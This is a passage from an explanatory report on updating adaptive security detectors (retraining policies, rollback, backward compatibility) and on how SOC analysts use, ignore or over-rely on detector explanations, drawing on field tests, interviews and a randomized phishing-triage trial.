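The table shows how each policy would apply to the backup job that starts on 3 March. In this example, scheduled releases come out on the first of the month, a drift monitor reports a shift after five uploads above the limit, and an analyst takes three more days to find out about the backup and approve a baseline of 400 MB.

| Policy | Version in force when an alert fires | Alerts before the backup counts as normal | What an auditor can reconstruct | What rollback costs |
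| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous updating | That morning's, one of 365 a year | 16 | Any alert, if the team saved every state or a complete update log | Everything learned since the restored state |
| Monthly releases | The release of the 1st | 29 | Any alert, from 12 stored releases a year | About a month of learning |
| Drift alarm and approval | The last approved version | 8 | Any alert, and who approved the version and why | Everything learned since the previous approval, perhaps months |
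| Frozen detector beside an adaptive one | Both, so the alert must name its source | 16 for the adaptive detector, no limit for the frozen one | The frozen detector's alerts from one stored version, the adaptive one's as for continuous updating | Almost nothing to switch, but the frozen detector is out of date |

Approval is fastest here because an analyst who knows about the backup can accept the new level at once, while the moving average approaches it gradually. With a busier analyst, approval could easily be the slowest. More importantly, if the uploads are theft, the analyst can refuse the update and the alerts continue, whereas the continuous detector stops alerting on the seventeenth day and the monthly one on 1 April.

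Real systems often mix these policies. *CyberSentinel* (2025) describes a detector that retrains every 30 days and tests each new model on past incidents before deployment. The detector also adjusts its alert thresholds as network activity changes, so an auditor who knows which model was in use can't tell from that alone whether a given score would have raised an alert.

The detector in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) retrains automatically, with no approval step. Every day the software measures the detector's accuracy on a collection of events that analysts have labelled. If accuracy falls below 90%, it trains new models on that collection and replaces the old ones. A new kind of attack won't lower the measured accuracy until an analyst labels an example of it. The check also reuses the events that the models learned from, so it probably overstates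 how well they handle new events. By contrast, *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) recommends that when a large shift persists, the team re-evaluate the model and retrain it under control, rather than let it learn automatically from unlabelled traffic.

A frozen detector is useful mainly when it disagrees with the adaptive one. On the seventeenth day of the backup job, only the frozen detector raises an alert, so the team knows the adaptive one has just started treating something new as normal. The disadvantage is that running both can add false alarms without catching more attacks. It would have done so in Momeni and colleagues' year-long test at Google, where the fixed model found no attack that the retrained one missed. That test didn't include an attacker who slowly shifts the baseline, the case where a frozen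 detector should help most.

A team can also combine automatic updates with approval. It could let the upload detector update automatically until the largest upload that doesn't trigger an alert reaches 300 MB, and require a person's approval beyond that. Updates within the limit would resemble the changes that a provider plans in advance under the AI Act.

### Undoing an update

Suppose the 400 MB uploads were theft, and the thief stops after the sixteenth. The continuous detector now has a mean of 344 MB. If the account goes back to 100 MB a day, 18 days pass before a 200 MB upload would raise an alert again. Restoring the state from 3 March brings the mean back to 100 MB immediately.

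Restoring the whole detector also erases 16 days of learning for every other account, so people whose habits changed for good reasons start triggering alerts again. The team can restore account 4417 alone if the detector keeps a separate baseline for each account. If it uses a neural network, the team must either discard everything the network has learned since 3 March or retrain it without the thief's uploads. In every case, the team must also remove those uploads from the training data, or later updates will make the theft look normal again. It should then rescore the events of the past 16 days, because other thefts may have passed while the limit was too high.

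Rollback also makes release dates an unreliable way to tell which version raised an alert. If the April release came out on the 1st and the team returned to the March release on the 15th, an auditor who looks only at release dates will wrongly attribute an alert on the 20th to the April release. Naming the version in every alert avoids this.

### How often security detectors need retraining

How fast a detector goes out of date depends on what it watches. *FlowXpert* (2025) trained a traffic classifier on recorded internet traffic from 1 March 2021 and tested it on later weeks without retraining. After one week, it recognised 96% of harmless traffic but only 44% of malicious traffic. After three weeks, its recognition of harmless traffic had also dropped significantly. A team that tracked only false alarms would have seen little wrong after the first week, even though the classifier was missing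 more than half of the malicious traffic.

*MANTIS* (2025) describes a deployed detector of malicious web domains that degraded much less. Its precision (the share of flagged domains that really are malicious) stayed within 3% on average after three weeks without retraining. The team retrains daily because it has the resources to, and recommends retraining at least every two weeks because the decline becomes noticeable after 14 days.

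A drift trigger can save much of this work. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) sorted 23,190 malicious Android programs by date and divided each of five malware families into batches of 50. One of their triggers is fitted to one batch and counts the outliers in the next. If 5 of 50 programs were outliers, the ratio of outliers to the rest is 5/45 = 0.11. If the next batch has 15, the ratio is 15/35 = 0.43. The trigger starts retraining if the increase, 0.32, exceeds a chosen limit.

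They compared three policies at telling families apart. The table gives the average accuracy of a small neural network with a clustering-based trigger, which generally did worse than the outlier count.

| Policy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Never retrained | 82.5% |
| Retrained after a drift alarm | 94.8% |
| Retrained on every batch | 96.7% |

The trigger required about 58% fewer models than retraining on every batch. For the largest family, which has 155 batches, the same reduction would leave about 65 versions to store and audit.

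A deployed detector would probably gain less from retraining. Each model was retrained on 30 programs from a batch and tested on the other 20, which assumes that correct labels arrive immediately. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the models on the test data, and they describe the results as an upper bound on performance.

Studies of models for IT operations also favour frequent retraining. In *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023), detectors retrained periodically caught more anomalies than those retrained when drift was detected, with similar precision. *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023) found that more frequent retraining always did better in the long term, although retraining sometimes made a model worse in the next period.

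### Whether the new version deserves to replace the old one

A drift alarm shows that the data has changed, but not that a newly trained model will do better than the current one. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an update as the weighted average difference in accuracy between the new and old versions over a future period. Suppose the new version would score 92%, 93% and 91% over the next three weeks, and the old one 94%, 90% and 88%. The differences are −2, +3 and +3 points, so with equal weights the update is worth about 1.3 points, although anyone who judged it on the first week alone would have rolled it back.

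Nobody knows these numbers when the decision is due, so the approver has to rely on a test with recent labelled traffic. How the team built the new model can distort that test. In some of the researchers' experiments, always deploying the new model did worse than never updating. They traced the average harm to the new models having to use the old model's feature scaling and having 512 training examples per class, compared with 2,000 for the old model. Under full drift, the average harm disappeared once each new model had its own scaling. With 2,000 examples per class, updates under gradual drift gained a further 0.38 to 1.67 points on three public datasets, mainly through fewer false alarms.

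The researchers also compared nine update policies, and none was best everywhere. Testing a new model before deployment helped when the new model had too little data, but did not help on average when it had as much data as the old one. Deploying every new model did at least as well as never updating in all 13 replays of real traffic in time order.

An approval step may not raise average accuracy for a team that trains its new models properly. A better reason to keep it is that a reviewer can reject a baseline learned from activity that included theft. The reviewer can also check which events the new version gets wrong, because average accuracy can rise even when the detector starts missing events it used to catch.

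### A more accurate detector can make the team worse

People who work with a detector learn when to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make the wrong decision for some of these patients because she still relies on the system's predictions for them.

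To measure this risk, they define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose a team runs 1,000 past cases through two versions of a detector.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

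Accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. The new version still gets 850 of the 900 cases that the old version got right, so compatibility is 94.4%, and 50 answers that used to be right are now wrong. Suppose an analyst knows exactly which 100 cases the old version gets wrong and always checks those by hand. Before the update, she and the detector together make no mistakes. If she keeps checking only those 100 cases after the update, they make 50, even though the detector alone makes 40 fewer than before.

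Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with a game. They hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to decide whether each of 150 objects was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers could accept the recommendation, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but paid nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every recommendation earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. To make money, workers had to learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

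Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for three groups of teams. In one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same, and in another it narrowed, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares. In the third, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. Teams with the narrower pattern improved. Teams with the new errors did worse than teams whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because the workers had to learn a new pattern.

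The game isolates the effect well, but it differs greatly from work in a SOC. Bansal and colleagues designed it so that nobody could become an expert in the task, whereas an analyst can check an alert against other evidence. However, the workers learned immediately whether each decision was right. An analyst may wait weeks to find out, so relearning a detector's weak spots could take much longer.

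Ordinary retraining does little to preserve compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. Every classifier improved, but average compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. A nightly update would change a detector far less than a 25-fold increase in training data does, so its compatibility should be higher.

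They also propose a way to improve it, by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

With λ = 1, an error on one of those cases counts double. In the experiments, compatibility could rise at first with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy noticeably more. Their longer paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), presents the same penalty, and a follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), describes an attempt to improve the trade-off by taking the individual user into account.

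Another option is to retrain users after each update, but Bansal and colleagues doubt this is practical when updates are frequent. Retraining takes experts' time, there may be too many changes to learn, and the changes often can't be summarised in a form people can understand. A change notice works for the backup account because only one limit changed.

The compatibility score also doesn't measure whether analysts' triage habits still suit the updated detector. If one type of alert has been false for months, analysts learn to close it quickly. An update that makes those alerts reliable introduces no new errors, so the score stays at 100%, but an analyst who keeps closing them will miss real attacks.

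### Malware that a detector used to catch

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) measures the same kind of loss in a security setting. It reports negative flips, cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, as a share of all cases. In the 1,000-case example, that is 50 / 1,000 = 5%. These flips don't show up in the change in average accuracy, which rises by 4 points because the new version also corrects 90 cases.

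In their main experiments, they updated detectors after every three months of data on two collections of Android apps, one with 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and a larger one from 2014 to 2018. They compared several update methods with and without a penalty much like the one Bansal and colleagues proposed. The table compares one method with retraining on all the data so far, using the smaller collection. Newly missed malware is the share of malicious apps that the detector caught before an update but missed after it.

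| Update method | Newly missed malware | Malware caught | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New data only, limiting changes to important parameters | 3.40% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| The same, with the penalty | 1.19% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| All data so far | 1.16% | 87.1% | 87.8% |

The penalty removes almost two thirds of the newly missed malware with little downside here. The trade-off was worse on the larger collection, where newly missed malware fell from 2.92% to 1.75% but the share of malware caught also fell, from 85.0% to 81.2%. A team that can keep its old data would do better to retrain on all of it. Ghiani and colleagues point out that this becomes impractical for antivirus companies, which receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day, but one organisation's detector may be small enough to retrain this way.

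The experiments are good evidence that updates can bring back old blind spots in security detectors, but they involved no people, so they don't show how analysts respond. A SOC can replay past attacks through each new version of its detector and list those that no longer raise an alert. This list is more useful than a percentage when there are few confirmed attacks.

### The case for detectors that people can read

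If people struggle to keep up with a changing black box, the team could use a model they can read directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should design interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, which is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box, and that most people never try to build an equally accurate interpretable model.

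The argument is strong on fidelity. A readable explanation that matched the black box on every event could replace it, and one that doesn't will be wrong about some alerts. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that even methods designed to extract rules from security detectors differed from the detector on up to 7.17% of network flows (exchanges of traffic between two machines).

Their own system, IDSForge, detects intrusions with readable rules. It trains a neural network on harmless traffic only, and the network turns each flow into a set of ranges. An encrypted web connection with an average packet length of 512 bytes and 14 packets sent might produce this rule:

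430 ≤ average packet length ≤ 610, and 9 ≤ packets sent ≤ 22

The software merges the ranges into a compact set of rules for each server. After that, detection no longer needs the network. A flow that fits none of the rules triggers an alert, and the explanation lists the conditions it violates in the nearest rule. For example, a flow with an average packet length of 700 bytes and 14 packets sent violates only the limit on packet length.

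Readable rules may catch as many attacks as other methods. Fu and colleagues report F1 scores of at least 98.79% on six public datasets, better than seven other anomaly detectors and about the same as detectors trained on labelled attacks. In live tests on replayed traffic, the scores were within 2.11 points of these. However, the figures come from the system's designers and from public datasets, and Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite earlier work showing that network models can do well on benchmarks by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

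Rules also need good features. The upload detector is easy to read, but it can't distinguish a backup from theft because its only feature is volume. It needs a better feature, such as where the files went, or a more complex model that can find patterns in less processed data. Rule sets can also become too large to read in full. IDSForge needed 15,850 rules for one dataset, although an analyst can still read the rule behind an alert.

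IDSForge updates its readable rules when analysts confirm too many false alarms. It generates harmless examples from the existing rules, trains the network on these and the false alarms, and then writes the rules again. Fu and colleagues offer a proof that the new rules still accept whatever the old ones did. That should prevent old false alarms from returning, but if an analyst mistakenly marks a theft as harmless, the rules may keep accepting it. SigmaHQ's exclusions pose a similar problem because its maintainers rarely withdraw them.

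Suppose an update widens the packet-length range from 430–610 to 430–720 bytes. The flow averaging 700 bytes raised an alert in March but fits the April rule. An auditor who reads only the April rule would conclude that the March alert was a mistake. The upload detector's limit, which rose throughout the backup job, has the same problem. So even with readable rules, the team needs to keep every version and the dates it was in force.

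## How analysts use explanations at work

Reading an explanation takes time, even when the detector's rules are clear, and analysts have little time during triage. A SOC can record how often analysts open explanations in their normal work to find out whether they think them worth reading. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes one such attempt by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories.

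### A field test with eleven analysts

The eleven analysts took turns handling incidents. One of their tools scanned files such as PDFs and labelled each one malicious, benign or uncertain. The tool was a classifier, not an anomaly detector, but its maintainers regularly retrained it. The researchers added a chart of the ten features with the largest TreeSHAP attributions, with red bars for features that counted towards "malicious" and green bars for those that counted towards "benign".

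The analysts already had an older, less organised display of explanations, so the test compared the new display with the old one, not with having no explanations. The researchers logged clicks and cursor movements in the software to avoid interrupting the analysts. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts over the two periods, and the researchers analysed the 17 that analysts promoted to "events" for further investigation.

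| | Before the new chart | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days recorded | 36 | 43 |
| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which somebody opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Average time those events stayed open | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

Analysts opened explanations in 22% of events before the chart changed and 25% after. With only eight events after the change, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%, so it is unclear whether the new chart made a difference. The jump in average time is no more informative, because the later average comes from only two events, one of which stayed open for 52 minutes and the other for almost a day.

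Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but their data can't establish whether it did, because they recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether the analysts were right. Analysts opened an explanation in four events. They agreed with the classifier in three of them, and in the fourth the classifier was uncertain. Any attack that analysts wrongly dismissed would be among the 2,817 alerts outside the analysis.

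A test of accuracy would also need far more decisions. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 80% to 90% takes about 200 decisions in each period. The researchers had hoped to add a survey about trust, but only one of the eleven analysts completed it.

### Why the explanations went unread

Nyre-Yu and colleagues call the deployment a failure for triage. They had assumed that analysts would triage better if they understood the model's reasoning, but they now think this was wrong. These analysts' work did not include checking the detectors. Their main dashboard showed the classifier's verdict next to other information about the alert, and the analysts could also inspect the file itself.

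Other tools had already handled the easy malware automatically, so the files that reached analysts were harder, and several accurate detectors often disagreed about them. An analyst who spent five minutes learning why one detector labeled a file malicious would still have to weigh the other detectors' results. The researchers also suggest that following the same manual steps for every file, whichever detector flagged it, may keep decisions consistent and reduce bias.

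The tool's location may have mattered just as much. Analysts had to leave the dashboard, open a separate program and expand a menu to see the chart. Some analysts also said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the researchers' one-day training session. The study can't separate inconvenience from lack of interest as reasons for not using the tool. A better test would be to put a short explanation in the main dashboard and see whether analysts expand it.

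### What the model's maintainers wanted

The researchers then interviewed three people who helped maintain the classifier. Their work does involve questioning the model's verdicts. They look for wrong or borderline ones, decide whether each file is really malicious, and choose which files to add to the training data. Sometimes they have to repeat the analyst's investigation.

All three said that the tool didn't show how confident the model was in its verdict. They also wanted to see the total weight of evidence on each side, because the ten features shown were only a small part of the calculation. If the ten bars added up to 3 points towards "malicious" but hundreds of smaller features added up to 2.9 points towards "benign", the chart would look decisive even though the verdict was almost a tie.

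The maintainers wanted definitions for feature names such as "pdf text keyword view", and a link from each feature to the part of the file that triggered it. They also suggested searching for similar files and examining the model's errors to see whether it needed new features. These requests are plausible, but they come from three people with different jobs in one organisation and describe what they expected to use.

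The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. The model's errors could therefore end up in its own training labels.

### Correct decisions with incorrect reasons

An analyst who doesn't read the detector's explanation still has to give a reason for closing or escalating an alert. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well analysts do this. In April 2025, twelve analysts at one European SOC were given six cases from its own recent alerts. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why. They had 30 minutes, their normal tools and a database of the company's machines.

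Three reviewers assessed the written reasons. They generally accepted a reason if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or if it would help another analyst. The table gives the number of analysts, out of twelve, who were right about each case.

| Cause of the alert | Correct decision | Correct reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | 11 | 1 |
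| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on an unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script that security software quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the correct decision 60 times out of 72 (83%). They gave no reason for three of those 60 decisions, and only 39% of the reasons they gave for the rest identified the true cause. They got both the decision and the reason right in 31% of all 72 cases.

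The gap is clearest in the developers' traffic. Eleven analysts recognised the alert as a false alarm, but only one wrote that it came from a developer test. Another wrote "download Ubuntu", which was loosely correct, but this SOC treats such downloads as suspicious, so that reason would have justified investigating the alert instead of closing it. Some analysts confirmed that they had decided because the activity felt normal.

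More experienced or confident analysts didn't reliably write better reasons. One analyst with more than ten years in IT wrote some of the weakest. The analysts who did best compared several log fields and looked up machines in the company database. Others complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was available. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts had trouble finding and organising the information under time pressure.

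The results may underestimate what analysts understand. The analysts had about five minutes per case and couldn't talk to colleagues, whom 92% of them normally consult when unsure. Some may also have known the cause but described it badly. On the other hand, these alerts came from fixed rules. With an adaptive detector, analysts might find the cause even harder to explain, because they would also need to know what the detector had learned by the time it raised the alert.

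The paper lists the fourth case as a false alarm, but a footnote says that the machine should never have produced this traffic and that the alarm was true. Leaving the case out hardly changes the overall result, with 85% of decisions and a little over 40% of reasons correct.

### What an analyst's note proves to an auditor

The record for the first 400 MB upload has a field for the analyst's verdict, name, date and reason. If notes elsewhere resemble those at this SOC, an auditor can use the notes to establish who closed an alert and when, but should be cautious about the stated reason, even when the verdict is correct.

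Some notes contain no independent evidence. In notes on the contact with an attacker's server, analysts sometimes just copied the alert's name, "Suspected Botnet", or other output from the monitoring software. An auditor who found the same words in the alert and the note might think that two sources agreed, when the analyst had only repeated the alert.

A note can also make sense to colleagues but mean little to outsiders. A reviewer who knew the SOC accepted "developer test" as a reason, while an outside reviewer rejected it as vague. Auditors are usually more like the outside reviewer. The team might accept "backup, fine" for the upload alert, but a more useful note would be, "The files went to the company's backup server. The IT department confirmed that a nightly job began on 3 March." An auditor can check both statements without asking the analyst.

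Software can record part of the investigation. The Sandia researchers combined logs from two systems to see which analysts had viewed an alert and whether anybody had opened the explanation. Similar logs could show that nobody looked up where the 400 MB went, but not whether an analyst who opened the page had read or understood it.

Language models make written reasons harder to interpret. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. One said their SOC now uses a language model to write text for incident reports. Such text may give a clearer reason than the analyst would have written, but unless the record separates it from the analyst's own text, an auditor can't tell whether the analyst ever reached that conclusion.

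### What analysts say they want

Most of the evidence on analysts' preferences comes from interviews and surveys. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) criticises how often research on AI for security evaluates systems outside the settings where people have to use them. Interviews can show why a tool doesn't suit an analyst's work, but not how often that analyst would use a better one.

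In *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Analysts generally preferred a short summary, known signs of an attack and a recommended next step over details of the model. One said they ignore long explanations during triage. Another wanted to know what evidence, such as logs or past incidents, supported a confidence figure.

Preferences also varied with the job. Tier 1 analysts wanted enough information to act quickly. Tier 2 analysts wanted to see how several alerts fitted into one attack, and tier 3 analysts wanted to see the model's uncertainty and internal workings. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that trust rises with some explanation and falls with too much. They based this on coding what interviewees said about trust, so it doesn't establish how much detail leads to the best decisions.

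Some of the preferences could make errors harder to notice. Participants were willing to accept explanations from a less accurate system if the explanations seemed relevant and came with evidence. One participant thought explanations that were right 60% of the time would still save time, because analysts would learn from experience to recognize the wrong ones. But analysts need feedback to learn this, and feedback in a SOC is often slow or missing.

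For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners. According to Rastogi and colleagues, the study found that machine-learning tools often lack explanations with enough context to act on. This agrees with the later interviews and with the Sandia maintainers' request for a link to the evidence in the file. In triage, a feature's attribution is less useful than the fact that made the feature unusual.

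More explanations don't necessarily provide that context. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that helps security analysts decide which software needs extra testing. Its model predicts whether a Python file contains machine-learning code. The researchers used both SHAP and LIME to highlight the words behind each prediction, hoping that two methods would be more robust than one. But SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong evidence for the prediction while LIME marked it as strong evidence against, which confused users.

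Users also confused the explanation with the model. Even after the researchers explained the difference, analysts tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its mistakes. The highlighting prompted one good question, which was whether the model should rely on ordinary programming words such as "def" and "print". That question could help a maintainer look for a shortcut in the model, but it would be of little use to an analyst during triage. Suh and colleagues base these observations on demonstrations to users and other interested people, not a formal evaluation.

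### What analysts ask of language models

Thurner and colleagues interviewed practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026, all of whom had used language models. The researchers asked whether each participant was describing something they had really done, to separate experience from expectation. This makes the study more informative than a list of wishes, although it still relies on self-reports.

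Many participants wanted a language model to give its reasoning and sources so that they could check its assessment. Others doubted that this would protect them. One warned that the sources aren't always reliable, and another had noticed that a model can give reasoning that looks sound for a wrong answer. Participants rated overreliance as the greatest of the five risks the researchers presented, and a few admitted that they don't always check the output.

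One SOC manager described a language model that kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious because they were large encrypted transfers and it had no information about the organisation's normal routine. The upload detector makes the same mistake with account 4417. Access to the backup schedule would help more than a fluent explanation of why such a transfer resembles theft.

Participants often recommended safeguards they didn't use. Almost all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, but only one said they used it. Interviewees' enthusiasm for explanations with sources is therefore weak evidence that a SOC has them or that its analysts would read them.

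Logs of real questions give a better idea of what analysts need. Thurner and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one SOC asked language models over ten months. Analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at and gathering context, and 31% of the questions were about understanding commands. They seldom asked the models to make high-stakes security decisions. The study doesn't show whether the answers were right. The questions also concern the activity on a computer, and explanations of that activity may be useful even to an analyst who never asks why the detector flagged it.

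### One alert, three readers

An explanation of the first 400 MB upload must answer different questions for the analyst who triages it, the maintainer who improves the detector and the auditor who later reviews the decision.

| Reader | Main question | Useful information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage analyst | Should I escalate this? | Usual and actual volume, where the files went, any known backup job |
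| Model maintainer | Does the detector keep making this mistake? | Similar alerts and their outcomes, how far the score was from the threshold, whether destination should be a feature |
| Auditor | Why did the alert fire, and why did the analyst close it? | The detector's state on 3 March, the original explanation, the analyst's reason and supporting evidence |

The Sandia logs and the interviews both suggest that a separate chart of attributions is a poor fit for triage analysts, though neither proves that a short explanation in the dashboard would also be a poor fit. There is less evidence on maintainers and hardly any on auditors. When Mink and colleagues counted the technical tasks their participants performed, vulnerability assessment and reverse engineering each appeared eight times, and compliance audits appeared once.

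The closest evidence on what auditors want comes from senior analysts in the study by Rastogi and colleagues. When an alert feeds into a legal or compliance report, these analysts want to trace and reproduce its explanation. Rastogi and colleagues recommend storing the model version, the time and a digital signature with every explanation. Auditors may want other things too, but we can't tell from interviews with analysts.

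Rastogi and colleagues also propose CORTEX, a system that would show a short explanation first and more detail on request. It would adjust the display to the analyst's role and learn from which panels they open. This could serve all three readers from the same stored record, but the display would then change over time, as the detector already does. Two analysts might see different explanations of the same alert, and one analyst might see a different version a month later. To establish what the analyst knew when closing the alert, the SOC would have to store the explanation as it appeared on the screen.

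## Whether explanations help analysts catch the detector's errors

The Sandia field test couldn't show whether explanations help analysts notice a wrong verdict. Researchers can test this in an experiment where they know the right answers beforehand and make sure some verdicts are wrong.

### How accuracy can rise while analysts miss more errors

An analyst who sees a detector's verdict either accepts it or overturns it. Two numbers describe how well she chooses:

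share of errors caught = wrong verdicts overturned / all wrong verdicts

share of right verdicts rejected = right verdicts overturned / all right verdicts

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "over-reliance" to mean accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice. They excluded several studies from their review for measuring only things like average accuracy or how often people agreed with the AI.

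Average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 verdicts, 90 of them right and 10 wrong. The table compares her decisions when she sees only the verdict and when she also sees each of two kinds of explanation.

| Display | Errors caught | Right verdicts rejected | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 5 of 10 | 14 of 90 | 81 |
| Explanation A | 2 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 90 |
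| Explanation B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 90 |

Both explanations raise her accuracy from 81% to 90%. Explanation A makes her agree with the detector more often, whether it is right or wrong, so she now misses eight errors instead of five. Explanation B helps her tell right verdicts from wrong ones. If the errors are attacks that the detector labelled harmless, explanation A makes the organisation less safe. A study that reported only accuracy would make the two explanations look equally good.

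### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

The best experiment with security analysts comes from Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. He tested a Microsoft product that examines emails employees have reported as suspicious, labels each one malicious or not malicious, and writes a short rationale. He recruited 167 analysts from outside the company, assigned them at random to three groups, and asked each to classify 25 emails:

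- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The sorted-queue group (59) saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.
- The assisted group (56) saw the same sorted queue with the agent's verdicts, and could open a text file containing the rationale.

Bono told the assisted group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts are correct. All analysts could inspect screenshots, links and attachments for each email, and their pay depended on speed and accuracy.

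The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. He reversed the verdict on some emails and gave them a generic rationale that suited the content. For example, an attack imitating a Microsoft 365 email received the rationale written for a genuine one. Each queue contained one attack labelled "not malicious" and one harmless email labelled "malicious". The table shows how often analysts in the assisted and control groups were wrong.

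| Email | Number in each queue | Control group wrong | Assisted group wrong | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack, agent right | 4 | 18% | 12% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, agent right | 19 | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, agent said "malicious" | 1 | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |
| Attack, agent said "not malicious" | 1 | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |

Analysts assisted by the agent missed 46% of the attacks it had labelled "not malicious", while the control group, working without the agent, missed 17%.

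The assisted group caught slightly more of the attacks that the agent had recognised and far fewer of those it had missed. Average accuracy would have hidden this difference. Multiplying the error rates by the number of emails of each kind gives an accuracy of about 83% for the assisted group and 68% for the control group. The improvement comes entirely from harmless emails. The control group wrongly flagged about seven of the 20 harmless emails, and the assisted group only about three, while analysts in both groups caught an average of about 4.1 of the five attacks in each queue.

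Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, and the difference in errors on harmless emails labelled "malicious" was not statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one such harmless email, so the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points in the error rate to a rise of about 25.

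### Faster work, and what happens to the emails nobody reads

Bono calculates that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. This assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and closes every email it considers harmless, so analysts read only the rest. The gain falls to 3.1 times in a harsher scenario, where a fifth of the emails are attacks, the agent misses a fifth of them, and a fifth of its "malicious" verdicts are wrong. In both scenarios, 83% of the gain comes from removing emails from the queue and 17% from showing analysts the verdicts and rationales.

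Assisted analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had mislabelled as harmless. If the agent had closed every email it called harmless before an analyst read it, the share of all attacks caught would have dropped from about 81% to 70%. Bono nevertheless argues that analysts gain little by reading these emails, because they usually agree with the agent. The published times suggest that analysts spent a little over half an hour on the 20 emails labelled "not malicious" and found about half an attack on average. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but two seconds is too short to open an email's files, so they are probably minutes.) Analysts would find even fewer attacks per hour in a SOC where attacks are rarer.

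### What the trial can't separate

The assisted group received the verdict and the rationale together, so the trial can't show which caused the extra misses. Some analysts may never have opened the file with the rationale. The order of the emails could also have contributed, because the mislabelled attack was always among the last 20 in the assisted group's queue but could be anywhere in the control group's. Comparing these results with the sorted-queue group's would help isolate this effect, but Bono's table of error rates doesn't include that group.

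The planted rationales were a hard test because Bono made sure that nothing in them obviously conflicted with the email, while an explanation of a real mistake might contain a clue. The trial also comes from the company that makes the product, although it reported the 46% figure, which is unfavorable to the product. The agent is not an anomaly detector, and it didn't learn from the analysts during the trial.

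For account 4417, a false alert about the backup job resembles a harmless email labelled "malicious", and Bono found no clear effect in that case. When the upload detector misses a theft, it raises no alert, so the analyst has no verdict to accept. The worrying result applies more directly to an assistant that reviews alerts, recommends closing some of them and explains why.

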